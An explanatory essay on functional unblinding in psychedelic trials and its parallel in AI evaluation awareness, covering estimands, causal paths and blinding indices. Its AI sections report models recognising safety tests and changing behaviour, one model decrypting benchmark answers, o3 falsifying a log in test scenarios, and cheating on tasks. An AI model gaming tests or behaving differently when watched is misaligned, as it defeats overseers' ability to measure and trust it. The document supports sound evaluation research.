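# Functional unblinding in psychedelic trials and its lessons for testing AI models that recognise tests

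## How drug trials use blinding, and how AI models recognise tests

Functional unblinding is the loss of blinding in a clinical trial because the treatment's effects, or their absence, reveal what a participant received. It affects psychedelic trials more severely than most because the drugs alter perception for several hours, and most participants can tell this from a placebo. Tests of AI models have a similar problem. Language models can often recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than they would in real use. In both fields, this recognition can affect the results, and the people who must act on them, such as a drug regulator or a company about to release a model, cannot easily tell by how much.

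### Randomisation, placebo and blinding

A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns participants to two or more groups, called arms. One arm receives the treatment under study and another receives a comparison. Because assignment is random, the arms start out alike on average in age, severity of illness, optimism and all other traits, including those nobody measured.

Trials need a comparison group that doesn't get the drug because people in trials tend to improve anyway. *Great Expectations* (Aday, Heifets and colleagues, 2022), a review of the methods of psychedelic trials, gives several reasons. Some illnesses get better on their own. People also tend to enrol when their symptoms are at their worst, so a later measurement will probably look better whatever happens in between, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Staff also pay participants attention and ask repeatedly about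 their symptoms, which can alter the symptoms. Changes in behaviour caused by being observed are usually called the Hawthorne effect. All of this affects the comparison group too, so subtracting its average improvement from that of the drug group leaves, in principle, the drug's effect.

The comparison is often a placebo, an inactive treatment that looks like the real one. Heifets and Szigeti (2024), in *Expectancy effects in psychedelic trials*, separate two terms that people often use interchangeably. The placebo response is every change in health that follows an inactive treatment, including changes from natural recovery and ordinary care. The placebo effect is only the part the placebo itself causes, which researchers can best measure by comparison with an untreated group. If depression scores fall by 12 points on a drug, 8 on placebo and 5 without treatment, the placebo response is 8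 points, the placebo effect is 3, and the drug adds 4. This arithmetic assumes that drug and placebo effects add together, but Heifets and Szigeti warn that they may interact.

Much of the placebo effect works through expectancy, a participant's belief about how much a treatment will help. Expectancy can also change how well a real drug works. Aday and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bingel and colleagues (2011) gave people the opioid painkiller remifentanil and varied their expectations of it. A positive expectation doubled the pain relief compared with no expectation, and a negative one eliminated it.

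Blinding, also called masking, means keeping participants, staff or raters from knowing who received which treatment. If participants cannot tell which arm they are in, the effects of their expectations should be about equal in both arms and cancel out when the results are compared. Blinding also reduces bias from the people running the trial. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, a reporting guideline, cites evidence that when investigators know the treatment, their attitudes towards it can affect whom they include and how they treat those participants. Staff may adjust a dose, add another therapy or agree more readily to a withdrawal, so that the arms differ in more than the drug.

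Raters score how ill a participant is, often from an interview, and a rater who knows that the participant took the drug may interpret an ambiguous answer as improvement. Trialists can often hide the treatment from raters even when they can't hide it from participants, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols. The exception is an outcome that participants report themselves, such as pain, because the participant is then the rater. Much of psychiatry has a similar problem, because a blinded interviewer still depends on what an unblinded patient tells them.

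### Why a full dose reveals itself

Psilocybin (the active compound in "magic mushrooms") and LSD change perception, the sense of time and the sense of self for hours. MDMA distorts perception less but strongly shifts mood and causes physical signs such as a racing heart and a clenched jaw. In the typical trial that Aday and colleagues describe, the participant lies on a couch for six to eight hours with eyeshades and music, focusing on whatever they experience while two therapists sit with them. They have already learned in preparation sessions what commonly happens. Such beliefs about what a treatment will feel like are called process expectancies (outcome expectancies are beliefs about whether it will work). When the experience matches the description, the participant has good reason to feel sure they received the drug.

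Identical capsules hide only the look of the drug. Participants on placebo have the same preparation and lie on the same couch as those on the drug, but after an hour or two, the lack of any effect is about as strong a clue to their treatment as a vision would be. *Evidence versus expectancy* reports that in one trial of psilocybin for alcohol use disorder, more than nine in ten participants correctly guessed which arm they were in.

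In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder. It finalised its guidance on psychedelic trials in 2026 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). According to the passage on functional unblinding, quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, participants who notice perceptual changes, and staff who observe them, may come to expect a benefit, while participants who notice nothing may come to expect none. Aday and colleagues add that people who hoped for the drug and conclude that they didn't get it may get worse out of disappointment. In the invented figures above, if participants knew which group they were in, the drug group's improvement might rise from 12 points to 14 and the placebo group's might fall from 8 to 6. The same drug would then appear twice as effective, with a benefit of 8 points instead of 4.

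Unequal care is a bigger worry in psychedelic trials than in trials of an ordinary pill, because conversation with therapists is part of the treatment. *Psychedelic assisted psychotherapy (2020–2025)*, a scoping review, notes that therapists who infer which treatment a participant received may change how they deal with that person. This may be unavoidable, because the sessions after dosing are for making sense of the drug experience, and a participant who had none has little to discuss.

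Randomisation balances the hopes that participants bring with them, because chance spreads enthusiastic volunteers across both arms and their enthusiasm raises both averages. It cannot balance beliefs that form after dosing, because the drug itself produces them unevenly between the arms. Heifets and Szigeti therefore want researchers to track expectancy and unblinding separately, and at several points in a trial, since both shift as participants gain experience. The two also affect each other. For example, someone who has read for years that psilocybin transforms lives will expect a great change once they work out that they received it, while someone with no opinion of the drug may not.

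Failed blinding is a common problem in drug trials, and psychedelic trials are an extreme case. *Expectancy in placebo-controlled trials of psychedelics* (Butler, Jelen and Rucker, 2022) argues that these trials probably overestimate the effect of treatment significantly. It also argues that blinding fails elsewhere in medicine, and that its failure should not automatically disqualify a drug from approval.

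### Safety evaluations and deployment

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. A safety evaluation tests whether a model does something harmful, dishonest or forbidden, and developers usually want the result before release. Testers write a scenario, run the model through it many times and score its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined evaluations at OpenAI in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task and is scored on how it responds. Other evaluations put the model in a short piece of fiction, such as one where somebody threatens to shut it down.

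Deployment is the real use of a model by people or automated systems. If an agent deletes a file in deployment, that file belongs to someone. In an evaluation, a tester has invented the file, the company and the colleague who sent the instructions. The scenario may look invented, for example because an incriminating email turns up too conveniently or everything depends on one moral choice. The test is useful only to the extent that the model behaves the same way in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, gives three reasons why it may not: tests can cover too few situations, they can be unrepresentative of real use, and the model can infer that it is being tested.

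Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on this. Public discussion of it grew quickly from March 2024, when Alex Albert of Anthropic described an internal test of the company's model Claude 3 Opus. Testers had placed a sentence about pizza toppings among many unrelated documents and asked the model a question it could answer only from that sentence. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence and added that it suspected somebody had put it there as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention. The remark did not affect the result, since the answer was correct either way.

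By 2026, a model recognising a test could have greater consequences. BrowseComp is a benchmark, or standard test, of how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way doesn't show that the model is good at searching.

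### Recognising a test, thinking of it, and acting on it

The pizza remark and the decrypted answers both count as evaluation awareness, and they are plainly different things. A model may be able to recognise a test if somebody asks. It may think of the possibility unprompted. It may change what it does as a result, which is evaluation gaming. (None of these words requires a view on whether models are conscious. They describe differences in a model's internal activity, its output and its behaviour.)

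A model can be able to tell tests from real use while showing little sign of it in its answers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internals are open to inspection. In all six, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, separated test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. The researchers then collected three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and had another model judge whether the answers showed any awareness of a test. The judge found no such sign in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, though it may have missed some hints because it was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt. The probe's reading of a particular prompt also did little to predict whether the model would mention a test in its answer.

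The models may hold the information that they are being tested without using it, much as a person could say what colour the waiting room was without having thought about it. Or they may use it without saying so. Researchers call awareness verbalised when the model states it in its reasoning or output, and unverbalised when it does not. When a model's output does not mention a test, a reader cannot tell from that alone whether the model had unverbalised awareness or none.

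Evidence about unprompted thinking comes mostly from the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) tracked the model o3 during training meant to improve its abilities. In tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of responses that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no such tests. The model's behaviour did not show a matching trend. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey and must then hand a copy to a safety board. As training went on, it reasoned more about who might be checking, but its rate of misconduct rose and fell and ended close to where it began.

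Another of their scenarios tempts the model to falsify a log. In this scenario, between the end of that training and the released version of o3, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not yet know whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has stopped writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight.

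Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to how they acted. Telling them what the evaluation was testing changed their success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. All six models also did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. These models seem to be misunderstanding the test rather than behaving well because they are being tested, which is the usual concern.

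Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work, tested a single task, and calls the result very tentative. It does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line reveals what the benchmark measures as well as that the task is a benchmark.

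Published rates of "evaluation awareness" often combine recognising a test with acting on that recognition. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) gives a figure from the Singapore laboratory Neo Research of 60% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, which counts cases in which the model both recognised the test and adjusted its response. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%. Its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the scenario as fictional, but it did not consistently act on this, so the low score does not show that the test fooled it. Anthropic's figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 likewise requires that awareness shaped "a substantive choice". The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that such a number does not give the direction or size of the change, which readers of the safety results need.

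The parallel with drug trials is imperfect because trial participants have consented to take part and know they are in a study, so blinding conceals only which arm they are in. A model that recognises a test has worked out that it is being studied, which is closer to the Hawthorne effect than to a correct guess about a capsule. In both cases, though, whoever decides whether to license the drug or release the model needs to know how much of the measured result would have appeared if the participant had been unable to identify their arm, or the model unable to recognise the test.

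## Deciding what the study should estimate

To work out how much participants would have improved without knowing what they took, researchers first have to state exactly which quantity they want to estimate, called the estimand. ICH E9, the international guideline on statistical principles for drug trials, encourages trialists to specify the estimand before they design the study. Some researchers start instead by choosing a control drug. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* (Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting the estimand first. Otherwise, two people can disagree about whether a trial was biased because they want it to estimate different things.

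### The paths from drug to outcome

Loewinger and colleagues consider a hypothetical depression trial that randomly assigns participants to a single dose of psilocybin (A = 1) or a dose of methylphenidate (A = 0), a stimulant used as an active placebo (a control substance with noticeable effects but no expected benefit for the condition). Shortly after dosing, the researchers record which drug each participant thinks they received, the belief B, and whether they think their depression will improve, the expectancy E. Six months later they measure depression, the outcome Y. X is everything measured before dosing, including participants' initial hopes for the treatment, which the paper calls "hype" to distinguish them from E. Z is anything after dosing that affects both expectancy and outcome, such as how the trip went.

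Psilocybin can affect the outcome by more than one path. It may ease depression through a process that doesn't depend on the person's hopes (the direct path, A → Y). Its effects may also be so obvious that the participant concludes they got psilocybin, becomes hopeful, and feels better because of that hope (A → B → E → Y). Or it may raise hope without any guess about the arm (A → E → Y), because an overwhelming experience can make someone optimistic even if they are unsure which treatment they received. X can influence belief, expectancy and outcome, but it cannot influence A, because A was assigned at random.

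Y(1) is the depression score a participant would have after psilocybin, and Y(0) is the score the same person would have after methylphenidate. The average treatment effect is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). No participant provides both scores, but random assignment makes each arm's average a sound estimate of what the whole group would have averaged on that drug. The average treatment effect includes every path by which the choice of drug affects the score, including those that involve participants' hope.

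This estimate remains valid when blinding fails, although unblinded trials are often called "confounded". Muthukumaraswamy, Forsyth and Lumley used the word in 2021, and *Commentary on methods for addressing functional unblinding and mechanistic uncertainty* uses it too. A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, but treatment in these trials is assigned at random, so no characteristic of the patients influences it. Belief and expectancy are mediators, because they arise after dosing and lie on the causal path from drug to outcome. Recruiting only people with modest hopes, or adjusting for hopes at enrolment, cannot fix the problem alone, because neither step addresses the hopes that form after dosing.

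Participants' beliefs about which treatment they received don't always determine how much benefit they expect. Suppose an open trial compares how well people absorb two formulations of vitamin E. Everyone knows which one they have, but nobody expects more from either, so the knowledge doesn't bias the comparison. Loewinger and colleagues contrast this with a trial that compares smoked DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, with the plant drug salvia in people who have never taken a psychedelic. The participants may be unable to tell which drug they got, but salvia is often unpleasant and may leave them pessimistic about improving. DMT could then look beneficial even if neither drug had a lasting effect. Asking participants to guess their arm would not reveal this problem, so expectancy (E) is the variable that has to match across arms.

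### Is expectancy a nuisance or part of the treatment?

Estimating the drug's effect apart from differences in expectancy requires a different estimand, the controlled direct effect. This is the average of Y(1, e) − Y(0, e), where Y(1, e) and Y(0, e) are the scores a participant would have with and without the drug if everyone's expectancy were fixed at some level e.

In the earlier invented example, losing the blinding doubled the drug's apparent benefit. The average treatment effect in the unblinded trial is 8 points, while the controlled direct effect, with everyone as unsure which treatment they received as in the blinded version, is 4 points.

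A sceptic will want the study to estimate the 4-point effect and leave out the other 4 points. Of those, 2 come from placebo participants who did worse because they were disappointed, which doesn't help future patients. The remaining 2 come from hope, which may fade once the drug is no longer in the news, or may be weaker in patients less keen than trial volunteers. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* describes a meta-analysis that found no statistically significant difference in depression outcomes between psychedelic trials and open-label antidepressant trials, where patients also know what they are taking. The trials differed in patients and in intensity of treatment, so this does not show that the treatments are equally effective. But it gives the sceptic some indirect support, because it is roughly what one would expect if much of psychedelics' advantage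 over placebo came from unblinding.

The opposing view is that no patient will ever receive the drug's effect without hope, because every patient in the clinic will know they are getting psilocybin and will hope it works. Butler and colleagues add that hope has measurable effects on the body. In one trial of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, knowing whether the stimulator was on or off changed patients' motor symptoms, and placebo effects involve the body's own opioids and dopamine. Psychotherapists have long considered expectation a part of all their treatments, and *Expectations and Motivations for Participation in Clinical Trials Utilizing Psychedelics* treats it as a possible mechanism of change in psychedelic therapy too.

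Muthukumaraswamy, Baggott and colleagues (2025) make the best statistical case for this view in *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*. They rely on an old distinction between explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment works under idealised conditions, and pragmatic trials, which measure how much difference it makes in ordinary care. They give the example of a drug that patients take for 30 days to make a tumour more sensitive to radiotherapy. In an explanatory trial, the control group would wait 30 days or take a placebo before radiotherapy, while in a pragmatic trial it would get radiotherapy at once, since that is what would happen without the drug. The researchers also accept that unblinding probably inflates the effects reported so far.

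The pragmatic argument justifies counting the effect of patients' hope, but not the effect of disappointment in the control group, because the alternative to psilocybin in a clinic is usual care, and hardly any patients there have just learned that they missed out on psilocybin. The argument also doesn't show that the hope lasts. Researchers who regard expectancy as part of the treatment should therefore want to know its separate effect and how long that effect lasts. Loewinger and colleagues define an estimand for this effect too, which compares outcomes at two levels of expectancy while holding the treatment fixed. Whether or not researchers count expectancy as part of the treatment, they need to estimate the joint effects of drug and expectancy.

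There may be no single "effect without expectancy", because Butler and colleagues think that drug and expectancy probably reinforce each other. If a drug adds 3 points in people with low expectancy and 7 in people with high expectancy, both figures are equally valid controlled direct effects. Researchers who report one have to state the level of expectancy it refers to.

The cleanest way to estimate these effects would be to randomise both the drug and expectancy. Ideally, a trusted physician would persuade half of each arm to be hopeful and leave the other half neutral. A more practical version adds a fish oil capsule to every dose, with a message that it may strengthen or weaken the antidepressant effect. No message sets hope exactly, so the comparison would only approximate the controlled direct effect. Showing that drug and expectancy interact would also require many participants. Muthukumaraswamy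 and colleagues calculate that a two-by-two trial of drug and therapy needs about 338 participants to detect a moderate interaction and 922 to detect a small one, and the same arithmetic applies to drug and expectancy. The two late-stage MDMA trials had 90 and 104 participants.

The alternative is to estimate the effect from an ordinary trial, using expectancy questionnaires and a record of everything that influences both expectancy and outcome. This requires assuming, with no way to verify it, that expectancy is as good as random among people with the same background, treatment and experience of the trip. Expectancy measured late also partly reflects the drug's success. Once aspirin starts to ease a headache, for example, the person feels more hopeful, and the hope eases the headache further. Such feedback can also hide a benefit. Loewinger and colleagues simulated a vaccine that halves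 the risk of chlamydia at each exposure, among students who became more careful once they caught the infection. Vaccinated students caught it less often and so stayed careless for longer, which hid much of the vaccine's benefit even though no student knew which injection they had received.

Splitting participants by which treatment they believed they got, and then comparing the arms within each group, undoes the randomisation. A statistician working for the applicant, Lykos, presented an analysis of this kind at the FDA's advisory meeting on MDMA in June 2024. The people being compared are not alike. A participant on placebo who thinks they got MDMA may be unusually suggestible, or may have improved by luck and concluded that they got the drug. Someone on MDMA who thinks they got placebo may have barely responded. Statisticians call the resulting error collider bias because, in a causal diagram,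 the arrows from the treatment and from the participant's other traits meet at belief. In a simulation by Loewinger and colleagues, this bias made a strongly beneficial treatment look harmful.

### The matching account for a model

For a language model, let C be the condition (test or deployment), B the model's belief that it is in a test, and Y its behaviour, such as whether it commits an unsafe act. "Belief" here means only that the model treats the situation as a test. A test may contain clues that produce this belief, which then changes the model's behaviour (C → B → Y). Tests also differ from deployment in ways that affect behaviour even without this belief. The tasks may be harder, shorter or more dramatic, which creates a direct path C → Y.

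The letters correspond to those in the drug trial, but a trialist wants to know the effect of A, whereas a developer wants to know the average of Y(deployment). Before release, the tests give only the average of Y(test). The effect of C on Y is the error in the test, and nobody wants a model's behaviour to depend on C at all. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* therefore classes the problem as one of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the study.

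The nuisance-or-mechanism dispute mostly disappears in AI testing. If a model behaves well because it takes the situation to be a test, users won't get that good behaviour when it takes the situation to be real. The exception is suspicion that would also arise in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates awareness caused by the artificial environment from awareness caused by the task itself. A request to help move a dangerous pathogen might look like a test wherever it appeared. If so, removing the suspicion would make the test less accurate.

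A model's belief about what a test is for roughly corresponds to expectancy in a trial participant. OpenAI found that telling agents they were in an evaluation had little effect, but telling them its purpose had a considerable effect. This resembles the difference between knowing which arm of a trial you are in and expecting to get better. The vitamin E trial illustrates the same difference in people.

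Measuring the error also requires choosing which prompts to compare. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Safety Validity Gap" as the absolute difference in a safety score between two versions of a prompt that mean the same but look more or less like a test. Across 35 models, an average of 18.0% of responses complied with harmful requests in their original wording. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The gap is therefore 4.8 percentage points if the graded prompt is compared with the original, and 1 point if it is compared with the "real" one. An absolute difference also doesn't show the direction of the change, so Nayan and colleagues report signed differences too.

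### Where the comparison between patients and models breaks

Two older ideas from psychology fit a model's situation better than functional unblinding does, because a model has to work out whether it is in a study at all, not which arm it is in.

The first is the Hawthorne effect, named after a telephone factory near Chicago where output rose among a group of closely supervised workers in studies from 1924 to 1933. The evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure it. Twelve gave at least some statistically significant evidence of an effect, and five clearly found none. The pooled odds ratio was 1.17, which would move a behaviour from 50% of people to about 54%. The studies varied so much that the reviewers doubted there was a single effect. The effect of being watched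 seems to depend on what the person is doing, and there is no reason to expect models to be more uniform.

The other idea, demand characteristics, means the cues from which participants can infer what a researcher hopes to find. The psychologist Martin Orne noticed that people in his experiments tried to be a "good subject" and help science, according to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*. This is closer to the case of a model that recognises a safety test and refuses because it infers that the tester wants a refusal.

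Knowing what the researcher expects does not always change behaviour, though. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some participants that the researchers expected them to share more of a dollar than usual. The share who thought the study's hypothesis was generous giving rose from 14% to 57%, yet average gifts were 35 cents against 32, a difference easily explained by chance. Two further experiments gave similar results, with 2,252 participants in all. The message strongly affected participants' beliefs about the hypothesis (the path from C to B), but any effect of those beliefs on behaviour (the path from B to Y) was too weak to detect. Likewise, showing that a model recognises tests does not establish that this recognition changes its behaviour.

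In some respects, models are far better subjects than patients. Testers can give a model the same prompt thousands of times, changing one detail to compare, with no memory carried over between runs, whereas a patient who has taken psilocybin can't then take the placebo with no memory of the trip. Testers can also examine a model's internal activations. But they can't directly set whether the model believes it is being tested and be sure they have changed nothing else. Researchers often use activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations as it runs, to make it treat a prompt as more or less like a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, point out that the added direction may itself affect refusal. When they suppressed neurons associated with talk of being tested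 in the model QwQ-32B, it refused fewer harmful requests. The reduction in such talk explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from a part of the neurons' output that affected refusal directly.

Models may also respond strategically, which patients rarely do. A participant who guesses that they got psilocybin becomes hopeful without any plan to influence the regulator. A model might behave well in a test because it has inferred that the result affects whether developers retrain or release it. It might also behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures evaluation awareness, notes that a model may act badly in a simulation because it can tell that nothing there has consequences, and *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* raises the same possibility. Nayan and colleagues found that describing a harmful request as hypothetical raised compliance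 by 30 points in one of the models they tested, Qwen2-7B. Researchers can usually guess that unblinding favours the drug in a psychedelic trial, but they have to measure whether recognising a test makes a model's behaviour look better or worse.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A model commits an unsafe act in 2% of the runs it takes for tests and in 7% of all other runs. It recognises 80% of test runs. The testers therefore measure

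0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 7% = 3.0%.

In deployment the model sometimes mistakes real use for a test. OpenAI researchers saw this happen, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports, largely when users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. Suppose it happens in 10% of real use. The rate in deployment is then

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 7% = 6.5%.

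The true rate is more than twice the measured one. The difference of 3.5 points is the effect of belief on behaviour (5 points) multiplied by the difference in how often the model believes it is being tested (80% in tests minus 10% in real use, or 0.7). If either factor is zero, the test is accurate. For example, a model that recognised 80% of tests but also mistook 80% of real use for a test would have a rate of 3.0% in both. If the 2% and 7% were swapped, the rate would be 6.0% in the test and 2.5% in deployment, and the developer might hold back a model that was safer than the test suggested.

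A high rate of recognition therefore cannot settle the matter alone. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. That was reasonable given that the evaluator didn't know the other factor, but the size and direction of the error remained unknown.

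The example also contains two different estimands: the rate users will experience (6.5%) and the rate when the model thinks the situation is real (7%). The second is the better figure for anyone worried about a later setting where the model less often mistakes real use for a test.

All of this assumes that belief causes the difference between 2% and 7%. Suppose instead that belief has no effect whatever, and that the test contains two kinds of prompt. Blatant prompts, such as a plain request for bomb instructions, are easy to recognise as tests and easy to refuse. Subtle ones are hard on both counts. In 10,000 test runs the results might be:

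| Prompt | Model takes it for a test | Runs | Unsafe acts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | Yes | 7,000 | 70 | 1% |
| Blatant | No | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Subtle | Yes | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| Subtle | No | 1,500 | 135 | 9% |

The model still recognises 80% of the runs. It commits unsafe acts in 2% of those (160 of 8,000) and in 7% of the others (140 of 2,000), so the overall rate is still 3.0%. A tester who sees only these totals would again predict 6.5% in deployment. But if real use brought the same mixture of prompts, the rate would be 3.0%, as the test measured. If nine in ten real prompts were subtle, the rate would be 8.2%, and recognition would play no part in the increase.

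This pattern appears in real data. For *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused in 34.7% of runs where it didn't mention a test and 79.8% of runs where it wrote that the user was testing its safety limits, a gap of 45 points. When each prompt counts equally, regardless of how many of its runs fall into each group, the rates are 38.8% and 73.6%, and the gap shrinks to 35 points. Part of the raw gap therefore reflects which prompts led the model to make that remark. Equal weighting corrects for this only roughly, because some prompts never led to the remark. Zhuang and Aranguri call the link between the remark and refusal correlational.

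Comparing runs of the same prompt removes the most obvious distortion, and experiments that alter the model's stated belief remove more, but neither method gives a single correction that fits every test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a cue that signalled a safety evaluation raised refusal of harmful prompts by 13.8 points and of harmless ones by 3.9, so the 5 points in the invented example would also change with the prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires the inputs of any safety evaluation to represent those of deployment, and this requirement would still apply if the model never recognised a test.

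## Asking trial participants what they think they received

The distortion caused by failed blinding depends partly on how much participants' beliefs about what they received differ between trial arms. Researchers usually measure these beliefs by asking participants. Nayak, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *Control Conditions in Randomized Trials of Psychedelics*, reviewed the trials that had done this and found that they varied widely in whom they asked and what they asked. These choices limit what anyone can later learn from the answers.

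### Whom to ask, and when

Participants' guesses matter most, but therapists and raters can bias a trial too, and one group's guesses are a poor guide to another's. *Control Conditions in Randomized Trials of Psychedelics* lists a 1966 trial in which therapists identified the drug correctly for 19 of 20 patients, while nearly every patient in both arms believed they had received LSD. Nobody had told the patients that the trial used two drugs. Blinding therefore seemed to have failed for the therapists but held for the patients.

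In a 2018 psilocybin study, researchers asked the staff who sat with participants to guess the study's design rather than what each participant had received, and none guessed correctly. But someone who can't work out a complicated dosing schedule may still recognise when a participant has taken a high dose of psilocybin.

The timing of the question also matters. In *Psilocybin Therapy for Clinicians With Symptoms of Depression From Frontline Care*, a trial that compared psilocybin with niacin, participants and staff all reported not knowing which drug was in the capsule when participants swallowed it. Two hours later they could identify the drug without error, so asking only at the start would have made the blinding look perfect.

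Participants asked only at the end of the trial already know whether they feel better, and they may base their guess on that. The best single time to ask is probably the end of the dosing day, when the drug's effects have worn off but there has been little time for lasting change in depression.

*Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research*, a letter about the late-stage MDMA trials, argues that asking participants repeatedly is even better. Repeated questions show when the blinding broke. In a psilocybin trial described in *Psilocybin in Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 79% of the placebo group correctly identified their arm after the first session and 80% after the second, so nearly all the unblinding happened with the first dose.

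### What to ask

The simplest question offers two answers, drug or placebo. Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*, analysed such answers from people who were microdosing (regularly taking a very small dose of a psychedelic). A forced choice doesn't distinguish participants who know what they received from those who are guessing.

A "don't know" option identifies some of the participants who are only guessing, but cautious participants may choose it even when they have a strong suspicion. Researchers can therefore ask anyone who chooses it for their best guess and record both answers.

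Some trials give participants a longer list of possible treatments. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study*, which looked for a dose of psilocybin too small to alter perception, researchers told volunteers that they might get a placebo or any of five drugs, including ibuprofen and a sedative, although the study used only psilocybin and placebo. Before the volunteers went home, staff asked which they thought they had received. A random choice among the six answers would be right one time in six, but because six of every eight volunteers received psilocybin, a guess of "psilocybin" would be right three times in four. The percentage of correct guesses is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the options and how many people were in each arm.

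Asking participants how confident they are in their guesses helps to distinguish knowledge from luck. In the trial of psilocybin for alcohol use disorder mentioned earlier, more than nine in ten participants guessed correctly, and their certainty after the first session averaged 88.5%, so few of them can have been guessing blindly. Researchers need to plan this measurement from the start. *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting* reports confidence ratings from only some participants, because the researchers introduced the sliding scale for them partway through.

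The last thing to ask participants is what their guess was based on. In the microdosing study, 55% said they had relied mainly on bodily or perceptual sensations, such as muscle tension, and 23% on mental or psychological benefits. Szigeti and colleagues provide a five-item questionnaire that records both the guess and its source. People can be mistaken about why they came to believe something, so their explanations don't prove what caused a guess. They are still useful evidence, because the cause determines whether researchers can use the guesses to correct a result.

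### Turning the answers into a number

A blinding index summarises the guesses. The Bang index, which the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues published in 2004, covers one arm at a time:

Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers.

"Don't know" counts as an answer, so it appears in the bottom of the fraction but not the top. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone is wrong. Take an invented trial with 50 people in each arm:

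| Arm | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 46 | 2 | 2 | (46 − 2) ÷ 50 = 0.88 |
| Placebo | 38 | 8 | 4 | (38 − 8) ÷ 50 = 0.60 |

Most people in both arms could tell what they had received, and those on the drug could tell more reliably. With only 50 people, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the placebo arm runs from about 0.39 to 0.81.

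The older James index, from 1996, combines both arms in one figure. It runs from 0, when everyone guesses correctly, through 0.5, when guesses are no better than chance, to 1, when everyone says they don't know. For a trial with two arms, the formula is

James index = ½ × [1 + d − (1 − d) × κ],

where d is the share of all participants who are unsure. The other term, κ (Cohen's kappa), measures how much better than chance the remaining participants did. It equals 1 minus the share of wrong guesses divided by the share that chance would produce.

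In the example, 6 of 100 people were unsure, so d is 0.06. Of the 94 who guessed, 10 (10.6%) were wrong. 54 people guessed drug and 40 guessed placebo, and if their guesses had been unrelated to treatment, 49.8% would have been wrong. So κ is 1 − 10.6 ÷ 49.8, or 0.79, and the James index is 0.16, which means blinding clearly failed.

A single figure for both arms can hide important differences. Suppose the two rows of the table were swapped, so the placebo arm scored 0.88 and the drug arm 0.60. The James index would still be 0.16, but the placebo group would now have worked out its treatment more reliably, so disappointment would be a bigger worry.

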